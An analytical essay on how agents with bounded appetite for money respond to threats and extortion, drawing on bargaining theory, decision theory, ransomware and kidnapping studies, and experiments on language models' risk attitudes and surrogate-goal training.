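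When the two sides don't know each other's attitude to risk, the theorem about risk-averse opponents may no longer hold. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, two people make incompatible demands and then wait, each hoping the other will concede. More risk-averse people concede earlier. When potential opponents are more risk-averse, a person does better if both sides come from the same population, as Nash's theory would suggest, but worse if they come from separate populations. Osborne also finds that when people can choose their opening demands, the less risk-averse can gain by pretending to be more risk-averse.

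The outcome also depends on how the talks are organised. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the two sides take turns making offers, and the only harm from disagreement is delay. Osborne points out that changing a player's attitude to risk in this model doesn't affect its opponent's payoff if the player still ranks riskless outcomes in the same way. For a family of utility functions that includes CARA, *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows that risk aversion can even increase a bargainer's payoff.

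Nash's model of threats also needs both sides to be able to commit themselves. In the seminar, Harsanyi says it covers games in which players can make irrevocable threats and enforceable agreements. If Alice can't commit herself, Bob has no reason to pay, whether or not he is satiable. Reinhard Selten later developed a stricter kind of equilibrium that rules out irrational plans such as pressing the button anyway.

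Enforceable agreements matter more to the satiable agent, because a settlement leaves it with only the money it needs. Suppose the linear agent takes $782 of the satiable agent's $1,000 and then breaks the agreement by threatening to destroy the remaining $218. A second round of bargaining on the same terms would leave the satiable agent with $85. The first settlement reduced its utility by 11%, and the second would take away about another third.

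## Whether paying cheaply invites more threats

A threatener who gets paid can come back for more, and anyone who hears about the payment can try the same thing. Whether they do depends on what they lose by making a threat and how often threats work.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose it costs the threatener m to make a threat, for example to find the victim and prove that he can hurt it. The victim pays the demand c with probability q. If it refuses, he carries out the threat with probability r, which costs him x. The threat is worth making when

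q × c > m + (1 − q) × r × x.

Alice demanded $1,000 and committed herself to pressing her button after any refusal, which would cost her $500. To come out ahead, she needed more than a third of her victims to pay, or more than 40% if each threat also cost her $100 to make. A post called *extortion and trade negotiations* counts a situation as extortion only if carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than never having made it. So unless the extorter gains something else, such as a fearsome reputation, only the chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile.

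A low concession threshold raises that chance, because the threatener can't see how seriously the victim takes him. Suppose he can destroy all $800 of the victim's money, and he thinks the victim's estimate of p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. He does best by demanding $80 from a linear agent. Half of such agents would pay, so he gets $40 on average. From an agent with CARA utility (α = 0.01), he does best by demanding $466, and 82% of them would pay, so he gets $384 on average. If each threat costs him $100, he threatens only satiable agents. Satiable agents also refuse less often, so he less often has to choose between backing down and carrying out an expensive threat.

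If the threatener can't tell satiable agents from linear ones, linear agents suffer as well. Suppose half of his possible victims are satiable. Demanding $466 from everyone then brings in $192 per threat, well above his $100 cost. The linear agents all refuse, and he may punish some of them, although nobody would have threatened them if all the possible victims were linear. Baumann makes the general point in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that resistance to extortion is a public good, and each agent is tempted to leave it to others.

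### What the payments use up

A satiable agent gives in less readily once payments have used up its surplus. The agent with $130 that needs only $100 will hand over $10 three times to somebody who can destroy $80, however unlikely he is to do it. Its threshold for paying a fourth time is a 12.5% chance that he carries out the threat, the same as a linear agent's.

Agents without a surplus differ in how fast their resistance grows. The table gives the threshold for one more $10 demand. The quadratic agent starts at its satiation point, and the CARA agent starts with $800.

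| Payments already made | Quadratic agent, $100 harm | CARA agent, $100 harm | CARA agent, loss of everything it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6.1% | 0.0035% |
| 10 | 7% | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 9% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 9.3% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

As payments make it poorer, the quadratic agent soon becomes almost as stubborn as a linear one. The CARA agent never becomes that stubborn if the harm stays at $100, and if it stands to lose everything, it becomes that stubborn only once it is quite poor. The agent with u(w) = 1 − 1/(1 + w) is easier to threaten when it is poorer, so each payment makes the next threat more likely to work.

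Suppose the CARA agent with $800 gets one $10 demand after another. Each time, it thinks that refusing carries a 1% chance of losing everything and that paying will end the demands. It pays 56 times and first refuses when it is down to $240. A linear agent would refuse the first demand, because with $800 it pays $10 only if the chance of losing everything is above 1.25%.

If the threatener had asked for a single lump sum at the same odds, the CARA agent would have paid at most $343. By asking for $10 at a time, the threatener gets $560, because the agent mistakenly treats each payment as the last.

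### How extorters pace their demands

In 1966, after Gulf Oil had invested $200 million in South Korea, the governing party asked the company for $1 million for its election campaign. Four years later it asked for $10 million. In *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, Choi and Thum (1998) use this case to introduce a model of a corrupt official who sells business licences and can't commit to a future price.

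Suppose entrepreneurs' yearly incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, opening a business costs $40,000, and nobody can recover this money by closing. There are two years, and a dollar is worth the same in both. An official who could commit to his future demands would ask for $40,000 each year, and everyone who could earn at least $60,000 a year would open a business. An official who can't commit will ask for $60,000 in the second year, because entrepreneurs who have already spent the opening cost will pay that much to stay open. They foresee this, so he has to limit his first demand to $20,000. Either way, he asks each business for $80,000 in total, and the same people open businesses.

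A small first demand does not reliably predict later ones, because the official keeps it small to draw people in. The entrepreneurs in this model are risk-neutral, so this result does not depend on satiability. But a satiable agent is especially likely to misread a small demand, because it hardly notices the loss.

Choi and Thum then let entrepreneurs choose a second way of doing business, with no set-up cost but higher running costs, say $30,000 a year. Someone who earns $60,000 can now pay the first demand of $20,000, make a profit of $10,000, and leave before the second demand. The official can't see who has chosen which method, and no fixed second demand works for him any longer. If he always asks for a lot, too many people choose the method that lets them leave, but if he always asks for little, so many choose the one with the set-up cost that he would do better to ask for more. So he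 chooses at random, and with these numbers asks for about $86,000 two times in three and $35,000 otherwise. Choi and Thum think this is why corruption so often looks arbitrary.

The ability to leave is one limit on what an extorter can take. Keeping that ability wastes money, because it means avoiding the method with a set-up cost, even though that method is cheaper over two years. A satiable agent could cover the waste out of its surplus.

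A second limit is that the extorter wants to have a victim next year. According to Choi and Thum, an official who expects to stay in power asks for less at first, while one who expects to be replaced by another corrupt official asks for more. *The Extortion Relationship* (2016), which simulates criminals and their victims, describes systematic extortion as a long-term parasitic relationship, and a parasite does badly if it kills its host. But extorters who leave something behind may also learn exactly how much they can take. At the Fulton Fish Market in Manhattan, the Mafia made dealers hire its loading companies, so it knew how much fish each dealer sold and could charge accordingly. Loading costs fell by 70% when the city brought in a regulator in 1995. A victim that pays $10 without complaint also reveals information about how much an extorter can take.

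### A reputation for refusing

If paying attracts threats, refusing might keep them away. Baumann says that the cost of giving in to a $10,000 demand may be much more than $10,000, because other people learn that the victim pays. (Striking an ordinary bargain has the opposite effect, since it attracts people who want to trade.)

Game theorists at first had trouble explaining this. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain either accepts the competition or starts a price war that hurts both. A victim facing a series of threats is in the same position as the chain, with threateners as the rivals, payment as acceptance and refusal as the price war.

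In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it doesn't fight. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-to-last town would frighten nobody either, and the chain doesn't fight there. The same reasoning works back to the first town. Selten called this a paradox because the logic seemed sound, but hardly anyone would expect a real chain to behave that way. Common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

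Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little doubt about the chain's motives is enough for it to deter rivals. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars, and each would gain as much from an easy entry as it would lose in a fight. An ordinary chain then acts like one that enjoys fighting, and no rival enters until only three towns are left. If the chance is one in a thousand, no rival enters until nine are left. These thresholds are the same whether there are twenty towns or a thousand. But once the chain gives way, every later rival is sure that it doesn't enjoy price wars and moves in.

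Kreps and Wilson assume that the chain gains more from keeping one rival away than it loses in a fight. That may not be true of a satiable agent. If refusing carries a 1% chance of losing everything, the CARA agent with $800 should refuse only if doing so spares it at least 35 payments of $10, including the current one. The agent can still benefit from a reputation for refusing, but only over a long future.

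Threateners have reputations too. Baumann notes that carrying out a threat makes the next one more credible, though he expects the damage to the threatener's standing to outweigh this in most cases. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let a single rival challenge the chain repeatedly, with each side unsure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting, hoping the other will give up first, even when each is almost certain to lose money for a while.

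A good reputation can itself be used to extort its owner. Barron and Guo (2019) study a principal, such as an employer, who deals with a series of short-term agents who talk to one another. An agent who has done no work can demand payment by threatening to tell the others that the principal cheated him. Such threats can destroy cooperation, but public signals of the work or the payments restore some of it. Someone known for refusing threats would be vulnerable in the same way if a threatener she had refused could plausibly claim that she had paid.

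### From single choices to policies

An agent can take the whole series into account by choosing between two policies. Suppose that a policy of paying means handing over c on n occasions, and that a policy of refusal means a probability π of losing h at some point. Refusal is better when

π < [u(w) − u(w−nc)] / [u(w) − u(w−h)].

This is the concession threshold with nc in place of c. If the agent has $800, the demands are for $10 each and the threatened harm is the loss of everything, the highest risk at which refusal is still better is:

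| Number of demands | CARA agent | Linear agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0035% | 1.25% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 60 | 13.5% | 75% |
| 70 | 37% | 87.5% |

With one demand, the linear agent accepts about 350 times as much risk as the satiable one. With forty demands it accepts 28 times as much, and with sixty, less than six times. Later payments reduce the satiable agent's utility far more than early ones do, so counting them all raises the risk it will accept by a larger factor than it does for the linear agent. But the gap closes completely only when the demands would take all $800, and then neither agent has any reason to pay.

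The risk π covers the whole series, so it depends on how quickly threateners notice that the agent refuses. Suppose there are forty possible demands and each refusal carries a 1% chance of punishment. If one refusal deters everyone else, π is 1% and the CARA agent should refuse. If nobody notices and all forty threats arrive, π is 33%. The CARA agent should then pay, while a linear agent should still refuse.

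An agent that can reach its satiation point faces a similar calculation. The agent with $130 that needs $100 should treat five demands of $10 like a single demand for $50, so when threatened with an $80 harm, it should refuse if the risk of that harm is below 40%. If it expects only three demands, its surplus covers them all, and it should pay rather than run any risk.

More threateners can make an agent harder to extort. Baumann considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same victim, each with something worse than the last. He tentatively thinks this would work badly for the extortionists, because a victim who can't satisfy them all has more reason not to pay any of them.

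### When threateners can predict the victim

So far, threateners have learned about the victim by watching it. Suppose instead that they can predict its policy before they act. If they never threaten an agent they know will refuse, π is zero, and refusing is better whenever paying would lower the agent's utility. A $10 payment lowers the utility of the CARA agent with $800 by only 0.000035 units, but that is enough to make refusing better, so its satiability no longer matters.

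This conclusion requires very good predictions. Suppose a threatener threatens only those agents he expects to pay, and punishes every refusal. If his predictions are right with probability a, an agent that pays loses c with probability a, and one that refuses loses h with probability 1 − a. Refusal is better when

(1 − a) / a < p*.

For a single $10 demand backed by the loss of all $800, a linear agent should refuse if the threatener is right at least 98.8% of the time. The satiable CARA agent should refuse only if the threatener makes fewer than one mistake in about 28,000. If the threatener is right 99% of the time, the linear agent should therefore refuse while the CARA agent should pay. The accuracy needed to justify refusing is much lower if paying leads to more demands. If an agent that pays would face sixty demands, 88% accuracy is enough for the CARA agent to refuse.

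An agent whose surplus covers every payment loses nothing by paying, so even facing a perfect predictor gives it no reason to refuse. It could still have a reason if it is unsure how much it will need later, which would give the surplus some value, or if it cares what the threatener will do with the money, such as using it to hurt other people.

Under causal decision theory, an agent that has already received a threat should choose the act with the best effects from then on. The threatener has already made his prediction, so nothing the agent does can change it, and the agent should pay if p is above its threshold. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, the agent should ask what would follow if its way of making decisions led to refusal. The threatener based his prediction on that way of making decisions, so he would probably not have made the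 threat if it led to refusal. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, gives a similar answer because the agent follows the policy that was best in advance, even if later information makes this look like a bad idea. Baumann says that such an agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

These theories matter most for threats between agents that have no contact, where the threatener can rely only on a prediction of how its target will respond. Baumann adds that an updateless agent might also decide never to make threats, because before knowing its place in the world it would have been as likely to become a victim as a threatener, and extortion destroys more than it transfers.

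A predicted agent doesn't have to refuse every time. Alice loses money if her victims pay less than a third of the time, so Bob could pay 30% of the time. This would deter her as surely as complete refusal, and if she threatened him by mistake, he would have some chance of escaping the harm. Yudkowsky has suggested a similar policy for unfair offers, which is to accept them just rarely enough that the other side gains slightly less on average than it would from a fair offer. But threateners have different costs, and one who could press the button for $50 would make a good profit from victims who paid 30% of the time.

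### Bargaining rules that discount threats

Two agents who can predict each other may want a rule for dividing things that gives neither a reason to make threats. The rule that had Bob pay Alice $4,750, an instance of what game theorists call the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, fails this test. Each side imagines a fight in which it tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and they then split equally whatever they save by not fighting.

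In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that this rule rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If someone acquires a weapon he doesn't want to use, but you would pay $1,000 to keep him from using it, the rule gives him $500. Diffractor suggests that each side's fallback should instead be whatever would serve it best if negotiations broke down, given the other side's fallback. Alice's fallback would then be to leave her button alone, and Bob would owe her nothing. Diffractor admits that there are often many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them.

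Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. The two sides imagine each going first in turn, and the settlement averages the two results. Whoever goes first picks an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. The settlement doesn't change if one side gets a button that destroys the other's utility whatever the other does. A player can still gain from a conditional threat, such as an action that spoils all of the other's options except the one the player wants. The gain depends on how much the player gets if the other gives in, and making the harm worse doesn't increase it.

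A rule that ignores threats can still leave a satiable agent with little. Under Nash's solution, the CARA agent kept $218 of $1,000 when it faced a linear agent, whether the money was a windfall or its own savings. Under the ROSE value, the CARA agent keeps all $1,000 if the money is its own and the linear agent can only destroy it, but gets only $100 if the money is a windfall that neither can have without the other's consent. At a ROSE settlement, both sides fall equally far short of the most they could have got, measured in money at their current marginal utilities. The CARA agent's shortfall always comes to about $100 on this measure, so the linear agent gives up only $100 as well.

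A commenter on Diffractor's first proposal doubted that functional and updateless agents could dismiss threats so easily. Such agents can choose any policy, including carrying out their threats when talks fail. If that policy gets them more, carrying out the threat is their real fallback. The same reasoning can support both a victim's refusal and a threatener's decision to follow through.

### Committing first

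Baumann sees no obvious way to decide between the two. Even if both agents could read each other's source code, the threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the victim might foresee that the threatener had committed to the threat and give in. Better prediction doesn't necessarily help the victim. If only one side can predict the other, the advantage may go to the side that can't, because the predictor sees the other side's commitments and has to adjust to them.

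In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. He is concerned with agents that consider only the consequences of their current options, even if somebody created those options by bullying them. He calls such agents bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and they give in to credible threats. Reputation usually keeps this behavior in check when the stakes are low. Such an agent won't hand its lunch money to a bully if that would bring more bullying, but it may give in when the stakes are very high.

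Whoever commits first gains, so each side wants to commit before it has thought things through. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but who fortunately couldn't make binding commitments. An agent counts as first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time.

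Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, they go to war. The same could happen to the CARA agent and the linear agent with $1,000 to divide. If the CARA agent insists on its Nash share of $218 and the linear agent insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of $825, their claims exceed the total by $43, and both could end up with nothing.

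In April 2025 another writer argued in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* that an agent could escape the other agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days the writer found a flaw that might be fatal to this argument. A more modest claim survived, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments, like the $43, from turning into a disaster.

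A satiable agent is at a disadvantage in such a race. Suppose it can have $218 without a fight, or insist on $900 and risk getting nothing. The CARA agent would take that gamble only if the chance of a clash were below 11%. A linear agent would take it at anything up to 76%, so it is much more likely to commit to an aggressive demand. To protect itself with a policy of refusal, the satiable agent has to adopt the policy before it learns that a threatener has committed himself. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that even this could be dangerous, because threateners lose income when their victims commit to refusing, and may punish one agent for committing in order to deter others.

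## Evidence from people, firms and language models

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether satiable agents give in to threats more readily. Such a test would need agents whose utility from money has a known ceiling. An experimenter would threaten them at different levels of wealth and count how often they paid. But the utility functions of people and firms aren't known, and the experiments that threaten language models don't give the models a satiation point.

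The closest evidence, all of it indirect, comes from risk-averse bargainers, insured companies, governments that can easily afford a ransom, and AI models choosing between gambles. Wealth, for example, doesn't show how much more an agent wants, which is what satiation depends on. The shareholders of a company with revenue of €1 billion may want the next million as much as they wanted the first.

### Risk-averse bargainers in the laboratory

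In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) ran three experiments to test whether risk-averse people usually get worse deals, as the theorems predict. The results supported the theorems only weakly, and the working-paper version (1985) suggests that focal points mattered more than risk aversion at the sums involved.

A focal point is a division that both sides expect because it stands out, such as an even split. Focal points would often help a satiable agent. The CARA agent that got $218 of $1,000 under Nash's solution would have got $500 if both sides had expected an even split.

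The effect may also have been weak because the stakes were small. Over small sums, most utility functions are almost straight lines. Even the CARA agent, which is extremely risk-averse by human standards, got 44% of $100. An experiment with modest payoffs could therefore find a small effect even if the effect were very large when large sums were at stake.

Embrey and colleagues had real people bargain over a sum of unknown size. The side that took the uncertain remainder bargained for something extra in return for bearing the risk. This result is about facing risk, which is different from disliking it, but it shows that a bargainer in an exposed position doesn't always get the worse deal.

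### Insured firms and ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Many attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them. A firm whose insurer covers the ransom is probably the closest real case of an agent that loses little by paying.

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks on companies, mostly Dutch, between 2019 and 2022. The cases came from police files and an incident-response company, which helps victims recover and sometimes negotiates for them. Of 430 victims, 28% paid. The median payment was €35,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to €431,000.

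They then used 382 of the cases to estimate separately what affects whether a victim pays and what affects how much it pays:

| | Share that paid without it | Share that paid with it | Effect on whether victims pay, other things equal | Effect on how much they pay, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 24% | 44% | None detected | 2.8 times as much |
| Theft of data | 25% | 40% | None detected | 4.4 times as much |
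| Fully recoverable backups | 27% | 11% | Much less likely to pay | None detected |

(The paper's abstract gives 5.5 for the theft of data, but the coefficient in its results works out at 4.4.)

Insured firms were much more likely to pay in the raw figures, but the difference disappears once the model accounts for other factors, including professional help. About half of the incident-response company's clients paid, compared with 21% of the victims who went only to the police, and insurers often bring in such companies.

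Revenue shows the same pattern as insurance. Firms with more revenue were not detectably more likely to pay, but they paid larger ransoms when they did. In the paper's text, the ransom rises by 0.12% for each 1% of extra revenue, but the coefficient in its results is 0.39. Depending on which figure is right, a firm with ten times the revenue pays between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much, so the ransom is a much smaller share of a large firm's revenue.

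Attackers don't ask everyone for the same sum, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that victims who lose little by paying give in more often. They can look up a victim's revenue in public databases, and they sometimes find its insurance policy among the stolen files. If a firm is willing to pay more, attackers can raise the demand until it is about as likely to refuse as any other firm. Its greater willingness to pay then raises the size of the ransom but not how often it pays. An insured firm that pays as often as an uninsured one, but pays 2.8 times as much, is still a better target.

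*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers the negotiations in more detail. It draws on 481 incidents from the same police and company files, so it is not an independent check on the first study, but it adds 237 transcripts of negotiations with 23 ransomware groups. Again, insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid. With other factors equal, attackers gave insured victims discounts that were about a fifth smaller. Firms with higher revenue also got smaller discounts.

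The paper's explanation for why insurance doesn't lead to more ransom payments resembles the argument about satiable agents whose resources are under threat. Cyber insurance often covers the income a firm loses while its systems are down as well as the ransom, so it makes both refusing and paying cheaper for the firm.

Suppose a firm faces a ransom of €100,000 and would lose €500,000 of business without the decryption key. With linear utility and no insurance, its concession threshold is 20%. If an insurer covers 80% of both costs, the firm bears €20,000 if it pays and €100,000 if it doesn't, so its threshold is still 20%. If the policy covers 80% of the ransom but none of the lost business, the threshold falls to 4%. If it covers 80% of the lost business but none of the ransom, the threshold rises to 100%.

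Insurance therefore makes a firm more willing to pay a ransom only if the policy covers ransoms more generously than lost business. Meurs and colleagues suggest that insurers should do the reverse, by setting higher limits for lost business than for ransoms or by making the firm bear part of any ransom. The firm would then have more reason to hold out, but would not be ruined if it had to pay.

This symmetry does not explain why insured firms pay larger ransoms. Insurance may let a firm afford a larger cost of either kind. Alternatively, firms that depend heavily on their computers may buy more insurance and also have more to lose, in which case the larger payments would be weak evidence of how readily insured firms give in.

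Backups most clearly support the view that a victim with little to lose is hard to threaten. A firm that can restore its files loses far less by refusing, which shrinks the denominator of its threshold. In both studies, working backups greatly reduced the chance that a victim paid. Partly recoverable backups had a weaker effect in the first study and no detectable effect in the second. But a backup protects something the firm still wants, so it resembles a satiable agent's hidden copies more than the agent's indifference to losing a surplus.

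At the other extreme, some firms pay to avoid bankruptcy. Meurs and colleagues cite interviews by Connolly and Borrion with 41 British victims, of whom eight had paid, mainly for this reason. This fits the prediction that a concave agent will pay far more than its expected loss to avoid losing everything. But a linear firm would also pay if the ransom were small enough, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the firms that paid were concave or linear.

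The transcripts also show that attackers lose business by refusing to haggle. The groups Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20% to 40%, and about a third of their victims paid. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of 8%, and only 7% of its victims paid. No victim paid after exchanging ten messages or fewer, while 45% paid after exchanging more than a hundred. Victims who mean to pay probably talk for longer, so the talking may not have caused the payments.

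This kind of selection also explains the "paradox" in the title. Across the incidents, victims paid more often when attackers opened with a high demand than when they set a low, fixed price. But attackers choose to negotiate with more promising victims, and those who keep negotiating are the most likely to pay. In the transcripts, a higher opening demand made payment less likely once the length of the conversation was taken into account.

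### Whether attackers come back

Meurs and colleagues found that attackers made a second demand in only 9 of 119 cases (7.6%) in which ransomware victims paid. If payment mainly encouraged the same attacker to ask again, most of these victims should have faced a second demand. Three more victims never received a decryption key, and eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all.

The second demands could be large. One organisation paid €10,000. The attacker then claimed this covered only one server and asked for about €1.3 million. The organisation had no backups and annual revenue of at least €100 million, but it refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Another victim paid €6,000, then another €4,500, and got all its files back.

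The first case shows that a small first payment can mislead an attacker about whether the victim will keep paying. The organisation readily paid €10,000, but then spent roughly twice the second demand on recovery rather than pay again. Perhaps it no longer believed that another payment would get its files back.

The study also found 17 organisations that were attacked a second time, some of which had paid the first time. None of those that paid was infected again within a year. Victims don't report everything, so some repeat demands may be missing, but the figures give little support to the idea that paying a ransomware gang usually brings it back. Gangs have a reputation to protect, because later victims would have less reason to pay if gangs often cheated those who paid.

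A payment could still encourage attacks on other people, and cases that follow each victim separately would not show this. Total ransomware payments do not settle the question either. A company that traces these payments counted $766 million in 2021 and $457 million in 2022. According to Meurs and colleagues, the company attributed the fall to victims' growing reluctance to pay, not to fewer attacks. The total then reached $1.1 billion in 2023, so refusals on this scale evidently did not make the attackers give up.

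### Concessions to kidnappers

Kidnappings offer a longer record of whether concessions encourage new threats. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can change at certain dates, and estimates how that rate responds when negotiations give terrorists what they want. From 2001 to 2013, such negotiations encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was between 26% and 57%.

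These effects are large, but they imply that refusing concessions would not prevent every kidnapping. If concessions increase kidnappings by 64% to 87%, a country that stopped making them would still face more than half as many as before.

The agent in the earlier example has $800 and expects forty demands for $10 if it pays. Suppose a policy of refusal reduces the number of threats by as much as these estimates suggest, to between 21 and 24, and each refusal carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The total risk of losing everything is then about 20%. A linear agent should refuse, since it accepts a risk of up to 50% to avoid forty payments. The CARA agent accepts only 1.8%, so it should pay, even though paying brings nearly twice as many threats. Kidnappers may behave very differently from the agent's threateners, but the example shows that refusal can be the worse policy even when paying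 encourages threats.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, is more doubtful that refusing concessions deters kidnappings. He began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation in 1972, and his team's early research found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether more kidnappings followed. Terrorists still kidnap Americans more than any other nationality, followed by the British, although the US government refuses to pay and the British government has a similar policy.

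The two works disagree less than this suggests. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". Brandt and his colleagues argue that there would have been even more kidnappings without the American policy, not that the policy reduced them from one year to the next. The policy could therefore be working even though Americans remain the most frequent victims, which may be because so many of them live and travel abroad.

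Jenkins gives several reasons why refusal may deter so little. Kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, without much regard to nationality. Some have never heard of the American policy, and others don't believe it. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and it has let families and companies pay ransoms privately. Many kidnappers also want publicity or a shield against attack, so the threat is worth making even if there is no chance of payment. According to Jenkins, catching and punishing kidnappers seems to reduce kidnapping most.

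Refusal can also put hostages at greater risk. A 2015 West Point study cited by Jenkins found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western hostages. The groups' hostility to the United States may explain part of the difference.

The money itself may also matter little to governments. In 1971 guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen and demanded $400,000, which the American government could easily have afforded. It refused to pay and did not press Turkey to do so. (The kidnappers, afraid that the police were closing in, let the airmen go and fled.) The government objects to paying ransoms because the money funds more terrorism and because hostage-takers should not be able to dictate what an elected government does. An observer who knew only how rich the government was would have predicted that it would give in. A satiable agent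 with similar objections could likewise refuse a demand that fell well within its surplus.

### How language models handle money and threats

Language models are easier to study under controlled conditions than kidnappings, because an experimenter can offer the same model the same choice at any stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest, while GPT 5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. All four frontier models in the study became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, but two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral.

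This is very different from how the satiable agents in the earlier examples behave. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of paying nothing or twice its expected value. When the expected value is $10, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would give up 5% of it to avoid the gamble, much like Gemini and Claude. When the expected value is $10 million, the CARA agent would prefer a certain $70, so it would give up more than 99.99%. An agent with the utility function w^0.81 and no other money would give up 15%, as the two models did, and its utility has no upper limit.

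The models are also less risk-averse than the AIs proposed in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. A model that discounts the gamble's $50 expected value by 5% values the gamble at $47.50 and takes it over the $40.

The benchmark paper suggests that the frontier models may respond to the stakes because they copy human patterns from their training data, but the cause isn't known. People in experiments with real payoffs also become more cautious, relative to the size of the gamble, as the stakes rise. According to the paper, a test at one scale can't establish a model's attitude to risk. A satiable agent is most vulnerable to threats when a threatener can take nearly everything it has, so a test with small sums could miss that weakness.

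Developers may be able to make models more risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training, which tries to give a model a lasting trait, can make it risk-averse even in settings unlike those it trained on. Of the factors the study examined, the amount of training text mattered most. The models were fairly small, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and came from only two families, Qwen and Gemma. The study does not show whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation. The same doubt applies to threats, since a model that avoids gambles in most settings might still ignore an extorter or give in too readily.

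Poker provides some evidence about models with something to lose. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) increased the cost of entering each hand, and most models responded by playing fewer hands and raising less often. The responses varied considerably, and some models became less aggressive without playing many fewer hands. Another condition gave one model a smaller stack of chips than the others. Chips are a resource that a model can run out of, but a higher entry cost also changes which hands are worth playing, so the models' caution may reflect poker strategy more than any dislike of losing chips.

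The experiment closest to real extortion is in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues. They wrote 101 scenarios in which a model represents a person or business under threat and has to give in or refuse. For example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless the business leaves the local market. Each scenario has a second version with a harmless threat, which in this example is to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to treat both threats alike, so that threateners could switch to the harmless one.

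Simply telling the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats worked badly. Two methods worked much better. One trained the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats. The other split the task into three steps: the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and answers that version without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

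These results show that developers can change how a model responds to one kind of threat without making it refuse threats in general. They don't show whether satiability makes a model give in, because the researchers did not vary how much the model or its client already had, or how much more either wanted. The training experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models.

Researchers could use the same scenarios to test satiability by varying the victim's wealth, the demand, the harm and the odds. Faced with a $10 demand and a $100 harm, a model with CARA preferences should give in at the same odds whether it has $200 or $2,000, while one with quadratic preferences should give in more readily as it nears its satiation point.

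If those preferences were only written into the prompt, the experiment would mostly measure how well the model follows instructions. A model told that it owns $800 loses nothing when a character in the scenario destroys the money. It would be better to first train a model to have satiable preferences, check those preferences with gambles at many different stakes, and only then threaten the model with the loss of something it had learned to value.
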